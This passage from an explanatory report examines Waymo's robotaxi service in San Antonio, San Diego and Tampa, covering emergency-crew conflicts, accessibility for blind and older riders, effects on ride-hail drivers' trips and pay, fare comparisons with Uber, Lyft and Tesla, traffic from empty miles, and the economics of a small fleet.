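Such a plan can tell a firefighter whom to call and how to move the car, but it doesn't make the car less likely to block a fire engine. The Dallas deputy's experience suggests that the training should cover how to drive a stranded Waymo away, since waiting for the company may take too long.

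Florida doesn't require such a plan, so Tampa's crews depend more on what Waymo offers voluntarily. There are no prominent reports of a Waymo obstructing them since the service began.

San Diego has had more warning and more public debate. Waymo said in November 2025 that it was already training first responders there, ten months before the first public rides. It did not say how many people it had trained or what they practiced. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that the council's September resolution followed months of headlines about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews elsewhere.

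San Diego's most serious known incident took place on November 17 at a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy trolley station downtown. A Waymo got stuck on the tracks and, with the warning lights flashing and the gates down, reversed through a gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The entry says a train was approaching but lists no report that it hit the car. It is based on press coverage and a widely shared video, with no official document on the incident.

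Breaking the gate was probably the right decision. Rail safety groups tell drivers trapped on a crossing to drive through the gate rather than risk being hit by a train. The car's mistake was stopping on the tracks. Drivers are supposed to enter a crossing only when there is enough room on the far side. The Waymo may have misjudged that space, or something may have blocked its way after it entered.

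It is also unclear whether the car reversed on its own or at a remote worker's suggestion. If it needed a worker's answer, its escape depended on someone being free to respond within seconds. San Diego's trolleys cross downtown streets all day, so Waymo should explain what happened and whether it has changed how its cars approach these crossings.

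## Who gains and who loses?

People who can't drive but can get into an ordinary car without help have the most to gain from Waymo in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Taxi and ride-hail drivers have the most to lose, though Waymo's fleets there are probably still too small to have cost them much. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in these cities yet, so most of the evidence comes from places where Waymo has operated longer.

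### Blind, older and disabled riders

Scott Young, board chair of Tampa's Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, said in Waymo's October announcement that transportation was the biggest barrier to his clients' independence. Many of them lost their sight as adults, stopped driving and now rely on family and friends for rides. "With Waymo, they get their independence back," he said. Bob Kelly, head of the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation, made a similar case for older people.

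Waymo chose these endorsements, which include no figures on how often blind or older people use the service. In May, before the launch, Kelly's foundation and the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind of California both wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo, according to Huneycutt. In December 2025 Waymo partnered with a San Diego group for older people to demonstrate its rides, *Waymo Comes to San Diego* reports. It is unclear whether Waymo gives money to any of these groups. A donation wouldn't make their claims wrong, but readers should know about it.

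The claims are convincing anyway. Some people can't see well enough to drive, and buses don't go everywhere. Blind passengers have long complained about ride-hail drivers who refuse to take guide dogs, which can't happen when there is no driver. Under Waymo's safety plan for California, riders can make the car honk, which helps a blind person find it when it stops half a block away.

But a driver can do more than drive. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Leah Kaplan, who worked on a study of robotaxis and jobs at George Washington University, said it was easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". A taxi driver can carry groceries, fold a walker or help an unsteady passenger to the door, while Waymo's support staff can only talk to the passenger.

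This matters most for wheelchair users, who need a companion to use a Waymo unless they can move to a car seat, fold the chair and load it themselves. A heavy power wheelchair needs a ramp or lift and a way to secure it to the floor. The Ojai's braille labels and support handle don't meet those needs, and Waymo doesn't appear to have announced a fully autonomous car with a ramp for any of the three cities.

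Price also limits who benefits. Transit agencies run a door-to-door service for disabled people, called paratransit, and federal rules cap its fare at twice the ordinary bus fare. That is usually a few dollars, while a Waymo ride in San Francisco averages about $20. Waymo is more useful for unplanned trips, because paratransit passengers usually have to book a day ahead, but few people on a disability pension could afford to use it every day.

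### What has happened to drivers elsewhere?

San Diego's taxi workers opposed Waymo long before it carried a passenger there. Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, said the cars were "not fair competition". The taxi committee, chaired by council member Sean Elo-Rivera, warned in a failed protest to the California Public Utilities Commission that robotaxis would threaten the taxi industry's survival. Elo-Rivera objected to a corporation replacing people with machines "just to boost profits".

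Data from other cities support part of their case. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which collects data on gig drivers' trips and earnings, compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the whole country, using records from 2024 and 2025. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives hourly pay for four of those cities.

| Change over one year | Trips per hour, 2024 to 2025 | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 |
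|---|---|---|
| Five robotaxi cities together | −5.3% | – |
| San Francisco | – | −6.9% |
| Austin | – | −5.3% |
| Los Angeles | Nearly −10% | −4.7% |
| Phoenix | – | −3.8% |
| Nationwide | −2.6% | +1.0% |

The difference in trips is fairly small. A driver who used to make two trips an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour week, would have lost about four a week in the robotaxi cities and two elsewhere. The difference in pay is more serious, since drivers must cover fuel and car payments from their earnings. Quartz describes drivers earning slightly more per ride but completing fewer rides, so they have to work longer for the same money.

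Newer figures are better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. In San Francisco, the median share of the fare that Uber and Lyft kept fell from 19.0 percent to 10.2 percent. The median price for riders stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip and incentives, another kind of extra pay, fell from $0.41 to $0.18, for a combined increase of 70 cents a trip.

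Quarterly earnings can rise even when hourly pay falls, because drivers may work more hours. If San Francisco's hourly pay had stayed 6.9 percent lower, drivers would have needed to work about 25 percent more hours to earn 16 percent more. Hourly pay may instead have recovered, but Gridwise's summary doesn't give it for the whole period. Average earnings could also rise because low-earning drivers quit.

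The fee cuts would make sense if Uber and Lyft were trying to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. If so, the companies have absorbed part of the cost of competition. But Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in a city, such as more or fewer people starting to drive for Uber. The earlier figures that look bad for drivers have the same limitation.

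### Does Waymo take trips from Uber?

Drivers lose less if people use Waymo for trips they would not otherwise have taken by Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow established Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compared 268 people who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never did.

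| Change from first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Began using Waymo | Never used Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Uber trips per person | −13.8% | −13.2% |
| Uber, Lyft and Waymo trips per person | +11% (22.8 to 25.3) | −12% (12.9 to 11.4) |

Both groups cut back on Uber by almost the same amount, which suggests that most of the Waymo trips were additional. But the people who chose Waymo were unusually heavy Uber users and may have been about to travel more anyway. Without Waymo, some of their extra trips might have gone to Uber drivers.

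Credit card data from the research firm Earnest suggest the opposite. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* reports that Uber users spent about 8 percent less on Uber each quarter after trying Waymo. The blog mentions no comparison group, though. One is needed because YipitData found that people who never tried Waymo also cut back on Uber.

The blog also reports that employment at San Francisco taxi and limousine companies rose 7 percent in 2024, and total pay 14 percent. Those figures leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are independent contractors and not on a company's payroll. Waymo was also much smaller in 2024 than it is now. It had about 14 percent of ride-hail spending within its San Francisco service area by January 2025, and the blog's latest figure for the city is about 27 percent, ahead of Lyft's 21 percent.

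### How many jobs are at stake in the three cities?

At 12 to 24 trips per car per day, 50 Waymos would make 600 to 1,200 trips daily. If a human driver makes 16 trips in an eight-hour shift, matching that would take 38 to 75 drivers a day, or about 50 to 105 full-time drivers to cover all seven days of the week. This is an upper estimate of the work drivers would lose to 50 cars, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed home. Thousands of people drive for Uber or Lyft in each city, so the average loss is probably too small for a driver to notice.

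Drivers who depend on downtown or airport trips could lose more than the average driver. Taxi drivers in San Antonio now compete with Waymo for airport trips, while those in San Diego still don't.

Waymo also creates jobs, though it doesn't appear to have published a number for any of the three cities. Workers have to plug in, clean and repair the cars, and collect them when they get stuck. If one depot worker could look after ten cars, which is only an assumption, 50 cars would need five workers on each shift, or about 21 employees to cover every hour of the week.

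Remote assistance adds few jobs. Waymo had 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars in February. Keeping that many on duty around the clock would take about 300 full-time employees, or five for a fleet of 50, and about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. Altogether, a 50-car fleet might support 26 jobs, a quarter to half of the maximum number it could replace. The new jobs also suit different people, since taxi drivers who choose their own hours may not want night shifts at a depot.

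The larger threat to drivers is still a forecast. S&P Global expects robotaxis to provide about 10 percent of US ride-hail trips by 2030 and to overtake human drivers around 2041. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in September 2025 that robotaxis would outnumber human-driven taxis in 10 to 15 years, or between about 2035 and 2040. Both forecasts depend on rides becoming much cheaper than Waymo's are now.

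### Are the rides cheaper?

Waymo was still more expensive than Uber and Lyft in Obi's San Francisco study last winter. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives the average prices for all three, and *Waymo Comes to San Diego* adds wait times and figures for Tesla.

| San Francisco Bay Area, November 2025 to January 2026 | Average price | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
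| Uber | $17.47 | 3.3 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 4.2 minutes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo charged 13 percent more than Uber on average, but 41 percent more on trips shorter than 1.4 kilometers (a little under a mile). For trips of 4.3 to 9.3 kilometers, Waymo charged $3.50 a kilometer, compared with $2.90 for Uber and $2.60 for Lyft. The blog describes this as a 2 percent premium over Uber, but the difference between its own figures is 21 percent. At those rates, an 8-kilometer trip (about five miles) would cost $28 with Waymo and about $23 before a tip with Uber.

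Competition from Waymo hasn't obviously made Uber or Lyft cheaper either. Obi, which looks at price offers, found that both had raised their average prices since April 2025. Gridwise, which looks at completed trips, found no change in the median San Francisco price over two years. In San Francisco, the money from lower platform fees seems to have gone to drivers.

Tesla's rides cost less than half as much as Waymo's, but passengers waited almost ten minutes longer. A rider who chose Tesla saved about $1.20 for each extra minute of waiting, a good deal for anyone who wasn't in a hurry. Tesla still had a human safety monitor in each of those cars, so it can't have lowered the fare by eliminating labor. The fare was probably an introductory price.

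### What does Tesla change in San Antonio?

Tesla began carrying passengers in San Antonio on November 9 (CultureMap San Antonio, *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio*, 2026), less than four weeks after Waymo opened to everyone there. Riders can now try a second robotaxi app, and Tesla covers neighborhoods that Waymo doesn't.

Tesla's San Antonio map covers about 274 square miles, compared with 59 for Waymo, according to a German article based on Electrek's reporting (Schock, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*). Tesla's map stretches from Loop 1604 in the north to just south of downtown. The airport is inside that boundary, but Tesla doesn't serve it, so Waymo still has the only robotaxi service there.

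Much of Tesla's San Antonio map may be unusable. A Tesla enthusiast tested where the app accepted bookings in four other Texas cities and found that the usable areas were 22 to 41 percent smaller than advertised. Electrek therefore estimated 160 to 210 usable square miles in San Antonio, still about three times Waymo's area. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* that the Houston map included downtown places Tesla wouldn't serve, and that the app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip.

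The number of cars matters more than the size of the map, but Tesla hasn't disclosed how many it has in San Antonio. An independent tracker had recorded no Tesla robotaxis in the city on the morning of the launch. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reported that Tesla opened there in April with two cars. Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) reported that it had 34 in Houston six months later. With 34 cars in San Antonio, Tesla would have one for every five or six usable square miles, compared with one for every 1.6 for Waymo if Waymo still had 36 cars.

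Tesla's cars in San Antonio apparently have no safety monitor. Schock writes that Tesla reports unsupervised rides in eight cities, and San Antonio is the eighth. But this is the company's own description, and Tesla has mixed supervised and unsupervised rides before, so passengers in San Antonio won't know which kind they are getting until the car arrives. In Austin in April, only about a dozen of Tesla's more than 40 robotaxis were fully driverless, and most of the others still had a safety driver.

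Tesla's driverless service had started in Tampa by July 22 (Healy, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa*), about six weeks before Waymo's first public riders there. There is no sign of a driverless Tesla service in San Diego. California requires permits for one, and Tesla didn't have all of them at the time of Obi's winter study.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, doesn't appear to serve any of the three cities, but it is Waymo's larger rival nationally. Apptopia (2026) found that Zoox's share of monthly robotaxi app users rose from 15 to 25 percent in the first half of 2026, while Waymo had close to 70 percent. Tesla's user numbers jumped after it opened new cities in April, then fell by more than a fifth in June. Many people may have tried Tesla's service once out of curiosity, then gone back to one with more cars.

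Tesla probably puts little pressure on Waymo's fares in San Antonio for now. That could change if Tesla adds a few hundred cars and keeps charging half as much as Waymo.

### Empty miles and traffic

A robotaxi has to drive to each passenger, and often to somewhere else after dropping them off. Suppose a San Diego rider takes a Waymo five miles from Hillcrest to Pacific Beach, and the car drives three miles without a passenger before or after the trip. The car has driven eight miles to provide a five-mile ride, or 1.6 miles for every mile with a passenger. If the rider had driven her own car and parked, the figure would have been 1.0.

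Three empty miles per ride is a plausible average. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week and provides about 500,000 rides, or eight miles per ride. Assuming the average ride is five miles, the other three, or 38 percent, are empty. California estimated a similar share for Uber and Lyft in 2018, so a Waymo that replaces an Uber may not add traffic.

The effect on traffic therefore depends on how people would otherwise have traveled. Roughly half of ride-hail trips replace walking, cycling or another more sustainable option, according to Streetsblog California's *San Diego Is Latest California City to Welcome Waymo*. For example, 100 five-mile Waymo trips would involve 800 miles of driving, including 300 without passengers. If half the passengers would otherwise have gone by bus or bicycle and the rest would have driven their own cars 250 miles in total, Waymo would add 550 miles.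 If the rest would have taken Ubers with the same amount of empty driving per trip, Waymo would add 400 miles.

Even so, 50 cars can't affect San Diego's traffic much. At 1,000 miles a week each, they drive about 7,000 miles a day, while people in San Diego County drive tens of millions. The problem would come with a fleet of thousands, concentrated downtown.

Cheaper rides could make congestion worse. *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (Maryland Smith Research, 2026) describes how Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh modeled competition between robotaxis and companies like Uber. In many cases, the robotaxi company cut fares to attract riders and its rivals matched them. More people then took rides, which increased congestion and waiting times. The result is theoretical, and San Francisco hasn't followed this pattern so far because Waymo charges more than its rivals.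 A price war between Waymo and Tesla would be a better test.

Operators can reduce empty miles by parking a car until someone nearby requests a ride. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) examines this choice, which also depends on the battery's remaining charge. But parked robotaxis take up space, and Streetsblog California reports that Santa Monica residents have complained about Waymos parking on public streets overnight and making noise at all hours.

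### Could buses and trolleys lose passengers?

There is no published evidence yet that Waymo has taken passengers from transit in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa, or brought transit new passengers by driving people to stations. In San Diego, if 50 Waymos made 1,200 trips a day and a fifth of those trips replaced a bus or trolley trip, the Metropolitan Transit System would lose 240 of its more than 200,000 weekday trips, or about 0.1 percent.

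One Waymo stuck on the trolley tracks at rush hour could easily delay more people than that, so MTS is right to worry more about blocked tracks than about lost fares, at least while the fleet is small.

Transit could lose more if robotaxi fares fell to a dollar a mile. A two-mile trip would then cost less than many bus fares. People who can afford robotaxis might stop taking the bus, which would leave MTS with less fare revenue to run buses for everyone else.

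### Can Waymo make money in a small city?

Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's profits separately but includes them in Other Bets, a group of ventures that loses billions of dollars a year. Waymo can afford to keep losing money for some time, because it raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to a TechCrunch headline cited in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*. PulseAugur's *Waymo leads AI robotaxi market with 500K weekly rides*, a machine-written summary, puts Waymo's reported value at $126 billion. That is more than $30 million for each car now in the fleet, so investors must expect the company to grow much bigger.

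Waymo hasn't published what its cars cost. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* puts the cost of building, equipping and deploying one at roughly $200,000, but it cites no source, and the figure predates the Ojai launches. At that price, the 16,000 extra cars Waymo would need to reach its reported target of 20,000 would cost $3.2 billion, which it could pay from its February funding.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on keeping the cars busy. It assumes an average fare of $15, a $200,000 car that lasts five years, and 21 depot workers for 50 cars, with each worker costing Waymo $50,000 a year.

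| Per car, per year | 12 trips a day | 24 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $66,000 | $131,000 |
| Cost of the car | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Depot staff | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Electricity | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Left for everything else | Nothing | $65,000 |

"Everything else" includes repairs, insurance, depot rent, remote staff and a share of the software's development cost. A small fleet would therefore lose money at 12 trips a day but could probably cover its local costs at 24. In San Antonio, floods can also stop the service for months. If Waymo left 36 cars idle there from April to September, it lost nearly $600,000 on the cars alone, though it may have used some of them elsewhere.

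Making a profit is much harder at the price the forecasts assume. S&P Global's projections, cited by Gridwise Analytics, suggest that robotaxis will need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable on a large scale, compared with about $3.25 for human drivers. At $1 a mile, a car making 24 five-mile trips a day would take in about $44,000 a year, barely more than the cost of the car in this example.

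With a $30,000 car, the same fleet would have about $12,000 per car left after depot staff and electricity. Tesla now sells its Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). Tesla may spend more than the selling price to build each car, but the price shows how far Waymo's costs may have to fall if Tesla can provide a reliable service with such a cheap car.

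Uber has an advantage because it doesn't own the cars. Tunca points out that Uber can attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission, while Waymo has to buy more cars. When demand falls, Uber's drivers bear much of the loss, but Waymo still has to pay for its fleet. General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis after similar costs grew.

Waymo may still have good reasons to operate a small fleet at a loss. It can learn how its cars handle Tampa's storms, and people who already have the app can use it when they travel. Waymo can also add cars in San Antonio before Tesla does.
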